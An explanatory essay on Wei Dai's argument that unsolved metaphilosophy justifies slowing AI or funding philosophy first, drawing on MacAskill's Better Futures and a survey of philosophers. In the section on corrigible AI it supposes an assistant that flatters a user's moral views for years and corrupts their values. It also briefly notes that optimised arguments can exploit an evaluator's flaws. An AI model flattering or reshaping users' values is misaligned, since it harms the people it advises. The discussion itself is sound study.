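# Unsolved Metaphilosophy as a Reason to Slow AI or to Fund Philosophy First

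## The argument and the terms it uses

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning good or bad. For example, a philosopher might ask whether insects can suffer in a way that matters morally, while a metaphilosopher asks how anyone could tell a right answer to that question from a wrong one, and whether a strong gut feeling about an imaginary case counts as evidence. Philosophers have long argued about such things, mostly without practical consequences. Since about 2010, a handful of writers on artificial intelligence have argued that the subject matters in practice. They think advanced AI will force humanity to settle many philosophical questions, some of them permanently, and that nobody understands philosophical reasoning well enough to trust the answers, whether they come from people or machines. They conclude that AI development should slow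 down, or that somebody should fund serious work on metaphilosophy first.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, has done the most to develop the argument. Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes him as known for his work on cryptography and cryptocurrency systems, and as a long-standing contributor to AI safety and decision theory. When Forethought interviewed him in June 2026, the first topic was whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future.

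### What makes philosophy hard to check

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes fits in a few lines. Multiplying all the primes in any finite list and adding one gives a number that leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list. Its prime factors must therefore be missing from the list, so no finite list contains every prime. A schoolchild or a computer program can check every step. If two mathematicians disagree about the proof, one of them has made a mistake, and they will probably find it quickly.

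In the 1980s, Derek Parfit made famous an argument from population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The argument starts with a world of ten billion people who have excellent lives. Adding ten billion people far away, whose lives are worth living but only modestly good, harms nobody, so the larger world seems no worse. Making everyone equally well off, at a level slightly above that world's average, then looks like an improvement. Repeating these two steps enough times produces an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, and the steps imply that this outcome is at least as good as the original world. Most people find this conclusion very hard to accept.

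The odd thing is that anyone can check the logic here too. What nobody knows how to check is which piece to give up. Perhaps adding happy people can make a world worse after all. Perhaps levelling is no improvement, or "at least as good as" does not carry over a long chain of comparisons, or the end point is fine and the horror at it is a mistake. Able philosophers have defended each of these, and no experiment or calculation shows who is right. (Mathematicians also start from axioms that no proof supports. But they mostly share the same ones, and where they don't, they can say so and carry on working.)

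Answers to questions of this sort are hard to verify because no experiment, proof check or quick outcome shows whether they are right. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for Forethought, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog calls this the biggest part of the challenge of getting good philosophy out of AI, though the essay is meant to give reasons for hope.

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai suggests that possibly no fixed number of rounds of debate is enough to settle a philosophical question, whereas a mathematical proof ends the debate after perhaps a couple of rounds in which people find and repair flaws. He compares philosophy to an idealised computer described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary program prints an answer and halts, so the user knows the answer is final. Schmidhuber's machine can edit what it has already printed, and it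 counts as having solved a problem if the edits stop after some finite number and the remaining text is correct. Even if the right answer has been on its tape for years, an observer can't know that, because another edit could always come. Philosophy looks rather like that to Dai, because people keep changing their minds as they encounter new arguments, and nobody can say when they have finished.

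Solving metaphilosophy would mean understanding philosophical reasoning about as well as people now understand mathematical reasoning. Someone with a solution could show which step of Parfit's argument fails and why, and other competent people could verify the answer. Dai sees a precedent in science, where philosophers first tackled questions one at a time and later worked on the method for answering them. They did something similar with logic and mathematics, and metaphilosophy would do the same for philosophy itself.

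One reader of *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* doubted that anybody would recognise a solution to metaphilosophy, and suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning until they stopped disagreeing with one another and with careful humans. Dai replied that the models might all fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that no one had thought to test because no one yet knew they existed. That seems right, but a proposed solution to metaphilosophy would face the same difficulty unless it came with a deeper explanation of why it works. Dai is asking for such an explanation, and nobody has a sketch of one.

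A critic who replied to *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), another of Dai's posts, raised a more basic doubt. The critic thought the concept was so broad that it covered any hard enough thinking, and suspected that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. Dai answered that this was "definitely a possibility" and that he wished more people were studying it. If the critic is right, metaphilosophy has no correct solution to find. Some of the original difficulty would remain, though. Another reader in the same discussion pointed out that people would then have even more reason to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before they hand the reasoning over to something smarter than they are.

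Philosophical competence is the ability to reach correct or well-supported answers to philosophical questions, which is different from the ability to write equally persuasive essays for either side. For example, an AI shows philosophical competence when it correctly tells a user that their favourite moral argument rests on an ambiguity. A corrigible AI helps its overseers, accepts correction and does not act on philosophical views of its own. If asked whether to create a billion digital minds, it would lay out the considerations and wait for its overseers to decide.

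Lock-in is a decision or state of affairs that later generations cannot reverse, such as when a government puts its army and courts under machines that will enforce today's legal code forever. In a less dramatic version, mentioned on Forethought's podcast, people keep rejecting results of AI moral reasoning that seem weird to them, and so lock in something mediocre.

A pause is a halt in building more capable AI, for example a ten-year treaty against training any model stronger than the best existing one. A slowdown only lowers the pace, for example through a yearly cap on the growth of computing power. Either would matter most if an intelligence explosion is coming, a period in which AI speeds up its own development and compresses decades of progress into months or years, leaving philosophers less time than they are used to having.

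### From probability to metaphilosophy

*Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* describes how Dai reached the subject by repeatedly asking where his latest interest came from. He liked science at about ten and the philosophy of science at about fifteen. At about twenty he found probability theory, which seemed to settle the philosophy of science. On the view that attracted him, a reasoner starts with a degree of belief in every hypothesis a computer program could express, gives more weight to shorter programs, and updates on evidence. All of scientific inference appears to follow from this procedure.

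Later puzzles raised problems for this recipe. Suppose someone makes an exact copy of a person overnight. On waking, what probability should that person assign to being the copy? The recipe deals with uncertainty about which world is actual, but the person may know everything about the world and still not know which of the two people they are. Forgetting raises similar problems. Dai and others made some progress, but in his judgement no one who has tried has found a full account of such reasoning.

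So Dai looked for clues in where probability comes from. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, had tied it to the theory of rational choice, and at about twenty-five he turned to decision theory, partly because it might be important to get it right for AI. This again brought some progress but no solution. By about thirty-five he was asking where decision theory comes from. It seemed to come from philosophers trying to do philosophy, so he asked what exactly they are doing. He had been writing on the subject since at least 2010, when he published *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, and by 2023 he reported that he was not getting far alone and that almost nobody else was working on it.

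This history is part of Dai's evidence, though he offers it only as one person's experience. He spent years on two well-defined philosophical problems that he cared about and that looked mathematical enough to solve, and he solved neither. The critic who doubted that metaphilosophy refers to anything had also moved to more abstract questions, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that he returned to concrete ones because he found the higher levels mostly abstract and confusing. He now thinks people get less confused by building institutions and technology, where they can test their ideas against reality, than by following long chains of reasoning in isolation. Dai asked him which philosophical questions he expected to clear up that way. His answer was mainly about practical judgement and his own values, which counts for something but is far from questions such as the probability of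 being a copy.

### Five routes to a good outcome

Dai stated the argument in its standard form in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), which began as a comment noting that someone else's list of arguments for the importance of AI safety omitted his. He wrote that a good long-term future appears to require right answers to many philosophical questions that are hard for us. He then listed the ways he knew of that things could still go well, assuming everything else about the AI works. Three of them come from a 2013 post, *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, which has most of the detail on why each is hard.

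The most direct route is for people to find the answers in advance and program them into the AI. The obvious objection is that philosophy has progressed slowly for centuries. A less obvious one is that its questions depend on one another. To know which states of the universe are valuable, the AI needs a complete moral philosophy, which depends on the philosophy of mind, metaphysics and aesthetics. To act well on that knowledge, it also needs decision theory, epistemology and the philosophy of mathematics, so the builders would have to solve more or less all of philosophy. They would also have to foresee every philosophical problem the AI might ever meet. Dai could name a few of these but worried about the ones he couldn't. His examples included what happens to ethics when agents can copy themselves, and what an AI should do when it discovers that the world is not made of the things its goals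 refer to.

Programming metaphilosophy itself into the AI would avoid that problem. If people understood philosophical reasoning well enough to write it down as an algorithm, the AI could work out the answers as questions came up. In 2013 Dai thought this might be the most promising of the three approaches, but only because so few people had tried it that there was no strong evidence it was beyond human ability. He added that he saw no progress and no clear hint of how to begin.

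Failing that, the AI could learn philosophical reasoning from humans, or consult simulated humans, without anyone understanding what the humans are doing. But it's hard to test or debug something nobody understands, and the problem is worse in some designs. Dai had in mind a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which the AI defers to an idealised process of human deliberation. As Dai read it, the AI would have to become superhumanly powerful before it could run that process, so no one could test the arrangement safely beforehand. It was also unclear what would stop the AI from causing a disaster in the meantime.

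A reader of *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* objected that the two halves could be tested separately. If engineers could already emulate human brains on computers, they could check the emulated philosophers in the ordinary way, then check that the AI faithfully consults a simpler process that everyone understands. Dai replied that he found it fairly convincing that cruder, brain-inspired AI would arrive before faithful emulations, so anyone who waited for the emulations would be too late.

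The version of this route that most resembles present-day AI is to train a model on human philosophy. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai splits philosophical reasoning into three parts to show what could go wrong. People propose new ideas and arguments, they evaluate the ones they have, and what they have read and thought so far changes them in hidden ways that affect how they do both. A model might learn to evaluate reasonably well, but there is little data on where new ideas come from and none on the hidden changes. One option is to rely on the learned evaluator and have a computer search for the arguments it scores highest. Dai allows that this might work but doesn't see how anyone could be confident that it would. A familiar concern is that a powerful search tends to find arguments that score well because of the evaluator's mistakes.

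By 2019 other people had suggested two further routes, which Dai said made him slightly more optimistic. One is the long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity avoids irreversible choices while it works out what to value. As Dai describes it, everyone agrees to stop technological progress sometime after AI but before space colonisation, and people spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy, perhaps with AI help. He credits the timescale to an interview with the philosopher William MacAskill, and himself thinks the work is fairly likely to need at least a hundred years. The obstacle is coordination, because whoever refuses to stop gets a head start and the agreement has to last longer than any human institution has.

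The other route is to build corrigible AIs and leave philosophy to their users. It depends on the most things going right. Some users have to care about getting philosophy correct, and their AIs have to keep them safe and secure them a fair share of the universe's resources until they have the answers. There have to be enough such users for the future as a whole to turn out mostly good, and ignorance must not cause a catastrophe in the meantime. Dai's main worry is value corruption, in which AI changes a person's values, deliberately or by accident, in a way that better reflection would not endorse. An assistant that flatters its user's half-formed moral theory every day for ten years might do this without anyone intending harm. Even a cautious AI that asks its user what to do could do damage if the question itself shifts the user's values. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was most hopeful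 about this route and disputed the point with Dai at length.

Dai treats every route on the list as possible, but claims that competitive pressure, poor coordination and failures of human judgement make each one hard to complete without something going wrong. Dai therefore thinks a good outcome with AI is harder to achieve than it looks.

A commenter called Shmi objected that, outside mathematics, any claim that something can happen in only so many ways is an argument from lack of imagination. Dai replied that his list contained the routes he had thought of and those others found later, and that he had not claimed it was complete. He suggested that if people work on a problem for some time and every plausible approach they find looks difficult, that is useful evidence that the problem is difficult. Shmi, who had thought Dai was nearly certain that the list was complete, agreed and offered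 quantum gravity as a parallel. Physicists had dealt with electromagnetism and the weak force and expected gravity to follow, but half a century later they had made very little progress.

The list of routes had already grown from three to five, and readers of *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* suggested more. One suggested that progress in AI may make philosophical problems easier, just as computer tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma clarified how cooperation can arise. Another proposed turning the important questions into scientific ones, as has happened to many questions that once belonged to philosophy. The objection that the list is open-ended therefore has some force against anyone who treats the five routes as a proof, but less against Dai, who needs to claim only that no known route is safe to rely on.

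Shmi's other example is stronger. Early quantum electrodynamics had a defect called the Landau pole, a point at which the theory's equations break down. Soviet physicists rejected the whole approach for years because of it. Physicists elsewhere found ways to calculate with the theory anyway, and it became the most precise in physics, though by Shmi's account it is still mathematically inconsistent. Perhaps AI alignment can likewise make adequate progress without first repairing its foundations. But physicists knew they could live with the flaw because experiments kept agreeing with their predictions to many decimal places, and population ethics has no equivalent way to check its answers.

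### The premises and what follows from them

The 2019 post is about difficulty. It contains no recommendation to pause anything. To get from there to slowing AI, or to paying for philosophy first, takes more steps, and in full the case looks something like this:

1. A good long-term future depends on right answers to hard philosophical questions.
2. Humans do not yet answer such questions reliably enough to be trusted with them.
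3. AI does not either, and will not start to merely because it gets better at other things.
4. Humanity cannot safely postpone the questions until after advanced AI has arrived.
5. Delaying AI, or doing research on metaphilosophy, would make the answers noticeably better.
6. The improvement is worth what the delay or the research would cost.

Each of the five routes is a way of escaping one of the first four premises. The second premise would be false if people could find the answers in advance. The third would be false if an AI had metaphilosophy built in or had learned to reason as well as good human philosophers. The long reflection and the corrigible AI are forms of postponement, so they bear on the fourth.

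The middle premises also depend on one another, as Dai explains in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. He describes philosophy as a tree of arguments, counterarguments and further replies that grows exponentially and has no known depth. AIs can help to extend it. But philosophers who have read the same literature already disagree about what to conclude from it, and a literature written by AIs might be too large for any human to read in time. People would then either let the AIs draw the conclusions, which is safe only if the AIs are competent, or draw their own after reading very little of the literature.

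The six premises may be unlikely to all be true even if each one is likely. For illustration, if each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, which they aren't, the chance that all six were true would be 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. Whether that is too low depends on what it is supposed to justify. It would be a poor basis for a worldwide ban but a good one for a research grant. People who argue about Dai's case often seem to have different conclusions in mind, and it helps to distinguish four of them.

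The weakest conclusion is that unsolved metaphilosophy is another way the arrival of advanced AI could go badly, alongside AIs seizing power and people misusing them. The first four premises are enough to support this, even if they are only plausible. The 2019 post stops roughly here.

A stronger conclusion is that the problem deserves funding. This depends on the half of the fifth premise about research and on two standard tests, tractability and neglectedness. Tractability is how much progress an extra unit of effort would bring, and neglectedness is how little effort a problem receives relative to its importance. William_S, one of the more sympathetic readers in the 2019 discussion, accepted roughly this conclusion. He agreed that more effort should go into philosophy because much value might otherwise be lost, but not that hopes for a pretty good future are doomed without a great deal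 of philosophical progress. Dai allowed a significant chance that a pretty good future would not need so much philosophy, but thought it unwise to count on that when trying to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

The conclusion that AI should be slowed depends heavily on the sixth premise, because slowing AI would mean giving up much more than funding philosophers would. It also requires the fifth premise to hold for time itself, meaning that extra years must produce better answers. In his forum comments, Dai argues for pausing early, partly to give people time to work on metaphilosophy and on the philosophical competence of AI before the first human-level systems become everyone's advisers.

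The strongest conclusion is that AI should stop until metaphilosophy is solved. This assumes that nothing short of a solution will do, that a solution exists, and that people would recognize it. Dai's readers pressed him on the last two assumptions. Dai comes close to this conclusion. He calls it "enormously risky" to go through the AI transition without either solving metaphilosophy or making AIs competent at philosophy on their own, even with corrigible AIs to help. He has also suggested ending a first pause only when people know how to build aligned AIs that are competent at philosophy and strategy. But making AIs competent at philosophy may not require solving metaphilosophy. An AI could conceivably be good at philosophy before anyone understands why, as some humans are. The pause could then end with metaphilosophy still unsolved, but only if somebody could tell that the AI was good at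 philosophy.

Dai made his plainest statement about delay in 2025, in reply to people who were proposing to build a movement around the risks that remain even if AI never seizes power. He said that at least one of those risks probably cannot be solved or reduced to an acceptable level without a long pause, such as one of several decades, and he gave three examples. Addressing the welfare of AI systems may depend on understanding consciousness. Concentration of power may be built into the economics of advanced AI and have no good solution. Defending against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which may take decades or longer, judging from comparable fields such as metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics. He also feared that a movement whose members had staked their careers on their own solutions would make it harder to agree on a pause later.

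This supports a stronger version of the third conclusion, that AI should be halted for decades rather than only slowed. It doesn't establish the fourth conclusion. Only one of his three examples involves metaphilosophy, and he qualifies that one with "may". He requires an acceptable level of risk, which people might reach by some other means. His statement is also about what cannot be done without a pause, and concluding that there should be one still requires the sixth premise. His estimate of several decades is optimistic if his comparison is fair, because the fields he compares metaphilosophy with have each been studied for more than a century without settling their central questions.

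## How much a good future depends on hard philosophical questions

The first premise is that a good long-term future depends on right answers to hard philosophical questions. Many hard questions could stay open forever without harming anyone. Engineers can design safe bridges, for example, even though philosophers have never settled whether numbers exist. The premise holds only if people will have to act on some of these questions, and wrong answers would do great harm that later generations could not easily repair. Advanced AI could force people to act on at least three questions of this kind.

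### Three questions people may have to act on

One such question is which AI systems have experiences that matter morally. MacAskill (2025) discusses it in *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving the futures in which humanity survives. He and Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote two of the essays, think digital minds may one day vastly outnumber biological ones. If such minds have experiences and the law treats them as software, their owners can treat them however they like. Even minds that never suffer might have far worse lives than they could have had. And if death is bad in itself, switching them off may be a harm that people repeat billions of times. The opposite mistake could also be serious. If society gives the vote to systems that can multiply much faster than humans, they will soon hold most of the votes. If they turn out to feel nothing, humanity will have given up control of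 its future for no one's benefit.

A government can repeal a bad law on the ownership of digital minds, as governments repealed the laws that allowed slavery, though repeal doesn't help the minds that have already suffered. Protest and strikes by mistreated groups did much to end earlier injustices, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that engineers could design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy a servitude that is bad for them. Voting rights for digital minds look harder to take back, because the new digital majority would have to agree.

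Population ethics also becomes a practical question once a civilisation can choose how many people to create and of what kind. Suppose the same resources could support either ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each or a trillion people with a welfare of 2 each. The total view adds up everyone's welfare, so it prefers the large population, which scores two trillion against one trillion for the small one. On a critical-level view, a person adds value only if their welfare is above some positive level, and subtracts value if it is below. If that level is 5, the small population scores 950 billion and the large one scores minus three trillion, which is worse than having no population at all. The same disagreement arises over digital minds that run happily for the length of one task and then stop. A future full of them could be excellent on the total view but worse than nothing on a critical-level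 view.

A mistake about population size is easier to reverse if it leaves too few people than if it leaves too many. A small civilisation can grow later if the resources are still there, but one that has created a trillion people has no decent way to go back. The resources may not stay available, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the first wave of settlement beyond the solar system could capture nearly everything humanity will ever be able to reach, perhaps because a settled star system is easier to defend than to attack. The first settlers' population ethics would then shape most of the future, even if they had thought little about the subject.

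People who cannot settle such questions must still act, so they need a way to choose when theories give conflicting advice. A common proposal is to weight each theory by how likely it seems and choose the option with the best average score. This requires a common scale, which moral theories don't provide. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem with three versions of utilitarianism, each given a one-third chance of being right. The versions differ on whether there is a limit to how good or bad a future can be. "Common-sense utopia" is a future with a hundred billion happy, free people alive at any one time and very little suffering of any kind.

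| Outcome | No limits | Limits on good and bad | Limit on good only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

They then compare two policies. A cautious one gives a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. A bold one gives a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia, treated here for simplicity as the worst feasible future. Averaging across the columns as they stand gives the cautious policy about 0.53 and the bold policy about −333, which is far worse than extinction. Almost all of the bold policy's negative score comes from the third theory's value of −10,000 for the dystopia. Even if that theory had only a one in 5,000 chance of being right, with the rest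 split evenly between the other two, the cautious policy would still score higher.

But the table assumes that the best future is better than extinction by the same amount under all three theories. One could argue instead that suffering is equally bad under the first and third theories, since both count it without limit. The −1 in the first column would then represent the same amount of badness as the −10,000 in the last, which means multiplying every number in the first column by 10,000. The bold policy then scores about 1,667 and the cautious one about 167, so the recommendation reverses even though the policies and everyone's moral beliefs are the same as before.

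MacAskill and Moorhouse call such comparisons thorny and draw no firm conclusion about which policy is right, but they give a reason to reject the first scale. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using that scale would have had to cut the weight of the no-limits theory to less than a billionth of its previous value, just because the universe was bigger than expected. That seems absurd, so argument can at least rule out some answers. A mistake here could lead a careful, well-meaning government to accept a 20% risk of extinction.

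### How far a surviving future could fall short

These examples show that wrong answers could be harmful, but not how much of the future's value is at stake. MacAskill has tried to estimate this. He separates the chance that humanity avoids catastrophe this century from how good the future will be if it does. He measures how good that future will be as a share of the best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. In an earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He later moved close to 10% because of arguments about moral agreement and trade, then settled on 5–10% after more analysis.

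If these figures are anywhere near right, survival is the smaller part of the problem. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and a surviving future is worth 10% of the best. Making survival certain would add 20% of 10%, or 2% of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% of the missing 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. (Nobody can do either completely, and MacAskill thinks the second is probably harder to make progress on.)

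MacAskill and Moorhouse define value through gambles, so a future is worth 10% if it is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Accepting MacAskill's estimate therefore means thinking that survival is, on average, no better than a gamble with at least a 90% chance of extinction. They admit that their view is not intuitively obvious, and they distinguish thinking a gamble is better from thinking anyone may take it. MacAskill's estimate rose roughly tenfold because of arguments, without new observations, so it's wise not to rely on the exact figure.

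Even a very good future could achieve only a tiny fraction of the value that was possible, partly because the universe is so large. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, a paradise confined to the Milky Way would achieve about one twenty-billionth of what was possible. A civilization that used all of the galaxies could still fall far short, because the best uses of matter and energy may be much better than almost all the others.

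MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a limit on value mostly doesn't make a great future easier to reach. If the limit applies to the whole universe, and other civilisations are common, humanity's contribution is so small that its value still grows almost in proportion to resources. If the limit applies only to what humanity adds, and good and bad things count towards separate limits, one happy solar system may get halfway to the upper limit, and one miserable solar system halfway to the lower one. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars could therefore ruin its future by getting one part in 10²² wrong.

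That leaves views on which good and bad cancel out first and the limit applies to the remainder. A great future is fairly easy to reach on these views, but MacAskill and Moorhouse find them implausible. If a vast amount of misery and a vast amount of joy cancelled exactly, adding a single happy solar system would turn a future as bad as extinction into a nearly ideal one. This is a real defect, but people who think common-sense utopia would be good enough are probably relying on something like such a view. It's not obvious that the defect should make them give up that judgement, since the alternatives have strange consequences too.

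Dai had already argued that the stakes could be higher still. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018) suggests that astronomical waste, the value lost when this universe's resources go unused, may be small compared with the value that lies outside this universe. Dai starts from the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists. If it's true, there are probably universes with far more computing power than ours, and some of them probably contain simulations of ours. People here might then affect what happens there by finding a flaw in the computer running the simulation or in the psychology of whoever runs it. The simulators might also let them out, from kindness or because they want someone to talk to. He adds that beings in a universe with more computing power might work out what we will decide without simulating us step by step, and act on it.

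He imagines this as a project for a superintelligence descended from humanity, not something to try now. The superintelligence would first work out whether the project was wise, then spend some of this universe's resources searching for such universes and deciding how to influence them. It would have to solve a long chain of philosophical problems without experiments to check its answers. It could overlook the possibility, miscalculate its expected value, or fail to work out how to value unfamiliar beings in an alien universe. Any of these mistakes might waste more value than this whole universe has to offer.

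This reasoning may resemble Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger demands five dollars and promises a reward so enormous that even a minuscule chance that he is honest seems to justify paying. Dai isn't sure whether the comparison holds. He thinks a solution to the puzzle might show that people should ignore richer universes, but he doesn't find this highly likely. He adds that he is asking people to get into a position where they can work out the right thing to do, which is different from paying the mugger. This difference weakens the objection, but getting into that position also requires sacrifices, and anyone asked to make them will want to know how much of the case rests on other universes. The first premise doesn't depend on them, since a reader who dismisses other universes still has to deal with digital minds.

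### Five questions with an 80% chance each

MacAskill and Moorhouse list many more ways to go wrong, including the trade-off between happiness and suffering, the value of diversity, and how much weight to give to later generations. As with the six premises of the argument, good odds on each question can still mean poor odds overall. Suppose a good future depends on five questions and humanity has an 80% chance of answering each one correctly. If the questions are independent, and one wrong answer is enough to spoil the future, the chance of success is about 33%. With ten questions it is about 11%. (The 80% might also change with time, which matters for the case for a pause.)

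The questions are unlikely to be independent. A civilisation that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably think carefully about population ethics too. Suppose humanity is equally likely to reason well, with a 95% chance of getting each question right, or badly, with a 65% chance. The chance for each question still averages 80%, but the chance of getting all five right rises from 33% to about 44%. If a single factor decided all five answers, that chance would be 80%. Dependence could also lower it, for example if attention to one question always came at the expense of another. If humanity always got exactly one of the five wrong, each question could still have an 80% chance, but the chance of getting all five right would be zero.

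Positive dependence seems more likely, because many of the same people, institutions and AI advisers would work on all five questions. This makes the outlook less bleak, but it also somewhat supports Dai's argument. If success on all five questions depends largely on how well people reason, work on metaphilosophy could do more good than answering any one of them.

The other assumption is that a wrong answer destroys everything. With independent questions, the expected value of the future changes a good deal if a wrong answer destroys only part of what is left:

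| Share of remaining value that each wrong answer destroys | Expected value of the future |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 90% | 37% |
| 100% | 33% |

MacAskill and Moorhouse defend something close to the harsher rows. They compare the future to a person's life, which can be far from flourishing because of severe depression even when relationships, money and work are all good. In their toy model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average score is about 0.03, while a future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. The average future is therefore worth about 6% of an excellent one, which falls within MacAskill's range, though probably by coincidence.

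*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the model a major mistake because its factors can never fall below zero, although people could easily produce a future that is worse than nothing. Allowing negative factors would not fix this, since two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. The review adds that with hundreds of factors, the average future could be worth about 10⁻²⁰ times as much as a near-best one. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of factors, which nobody knows. The model shows how a world could do well on most counts and still lose most of its value, but it can't show that ours will.

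Trade could soften the effect of wrong answers too. Suppose most people want common-sense utopia while a small group wants to create as many happy lives as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the small group all the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they want. Only some people would need the right answer, provided they had enough bargaining power. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this the most likely way to reach a mostly great future, if such futures are as rare as they think. Trade works less well if two groups want all the galaxies for different and very specific purposes. Threats could also ruin the outcome. Someone who doesn't care about animals could extort concessions from someone who does by threatening to mistreat animals. If people spent 1% of all resources on carrying out such threats, and bad things weighed a hundred times as much as good ones,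 the future would be bad on balance.

### Whether a decent future needs much philosophy

William_S, the reader who doubted that a pretty good future needs much philosophical progress, wrote under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* that he meant something like human-descended beings who live happy lives but miss out on the possibilities in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*. Most people would gladly accept that future. A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* makes a related point about MacAskill's percentages. A future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one need not be barren, since our own world with all the harm and pain removed might be worth about that much.

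This objection is largely right. Much of the loss in MacAskill's estimates, and nearly all of it in Dai's argument about richer universes, is lost upside, and calling that doom would be misleading. Lost upside can still be enormous, and it is a good reason to pay for research, but it is a weaker reason to accept a long delay in AI and the deaths that would come with it. The objection doesn't cover every loss, though. Billions of mistreated digital minds would be victims in the ordinary sense, and a government that chose the bold policy because of a mistake about scales might get everyone killed.

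Ordinary decency might be enough to prevent such things. In the discussion under *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai wrote that, from a selfish point of view, he was a bit more afraid of surviving into a dystopia run by an AI aligned in some narrow technical sense than of everyone dying. The critic who doubted that there is a correct way to do philosophy answered that futures with astronomical amounts of suffering were extremely unlikely, and that much of the remaining risk came from the utilitarian urge to maximise the good. He thought people would avoid most of that risk if they aimed for "good enough" and followed standard humanist rules. He has a point about maximising, since few decent people would choose the bold policy even if the arithmetic favoured it.

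But decent people often disagree about who counts. Factory farms kill more than 70 billion land animals a year, mostly to feed people who are kind to their neighbours and their dogs. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this suffering may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the past few centuries. Whether or not that's right, kindness alone did not lead people to include chickens, and it won't settle whether they should include a program that outputs the words "I am happy". Decency probably rules out deliberate cruelty on a cosmic scale, but it is much less reliable at preventing harm that people don't recognise as harm.

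A more radical objection is that if there are no moral truths, there is nothing to get wrong. This comes close to making the first premise false for some people. On the simplest version of the view, one outcome is better than another just because a person prefers it, so someone who mainly wants their family and friends to live well may not need much from the future. But many people want more. MacAskill notes that they can refer to the preferences they would have after ideal reflection instead of the correct moral view, and still worry that the future will go against those preferences.

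They may even have more to worry about than people who believe in moral truths. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that without such truths there is little reason to expect different people's reflection to end in the same place. Two people might both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best and which physical systems produce them most efficiently. They would also have to decide how to reflect in the first place, including how much to trust their first intuitions and how far from their present values they are willing to go. (Besides, not all of the questions are about morality. Whether a machine feels anything seems to have an answer even if nothing is right or wrong.)

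So somebody still has to choose which ways of reasoning to endorse before handing the reasoning over to AI. The reader who made this point in reply to the critic added that the choice is urgent and that mainstream work on getting AI to do what its users intend doesn't seem to address it. The critic called this "not an unreasonable" position, but thought the best way to act on it was to improve global coordination, and feared that time for that was running out. An AI adviser that prefers simple moral theories and one that stays close to its user's intuitions might, after ten years of conversation, leave the same person with very different values. The person would probably be content with either result, and by then it would be too late to ask them for an independent opinion on which adviser they should have had.

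## How far human philosophical judgment can be trusted

The second premise is that humans do not yet answer hard philosophical questions reliably enough to be trusted with them. Professional philosophers are the obvious people to check, since they spend their careers on such questions. They disagree a great deal, small changes in presentation shift their verdicts, and their field moves slowly. These complaints support different conclusions, though critics of philosophy often treat them as one. Disagreement, for example, is an imperfect measure of reliability, because one of two people who disagree can still be completely reliable, and a whole profession can agree because everybody makes the same mistake.

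### What philosophers disagree about

The best evidence on disagreement among philosophers is the survey that Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report in *Philosophers on Philosophy*. In late 2020 they invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them at universities in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. Respondents could accept or lean toward one of the listed answers, choose several, or give another.

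| Question | Share who accept or lean toward each answer |
|---|---|
| Are there objective moral truths? | Yes 62%, no 26%, other 12% |
| Which kind of moral theory is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31%, other 18% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes 52%, no 32%, other 16% |
| One box or two in Newcomb's problem? | Two 39%, one 31%, other 30% |

Consequentialists judge acts by their results, deontologists by duties and rules, and virtue ethicists by the character behind them. In Newcomb's problem, a test case for decision theory, you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that holds a thousand dollars. A very accurate predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone.

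Philosophers are also divided on digital minds. In 2020, only 3% thought any existing AI system was conscious, but 39% thought some future systems would be and 27% rejected this. They were split almost evenly on whether flies are conscious.

If a government picked one of these philosophers at random and asked whether the mind is physical, it would have at best a 52% chance of getting the right answer. Including the philosophers who didn't complete the survey wouldn't change this much unless they were remarkably united. Some respondents may still know the answer and have excellent arguments that their colleagues fail to appreciate. But the disagreement is a good reason not to build any one philosopher's answer into a powerful AI.

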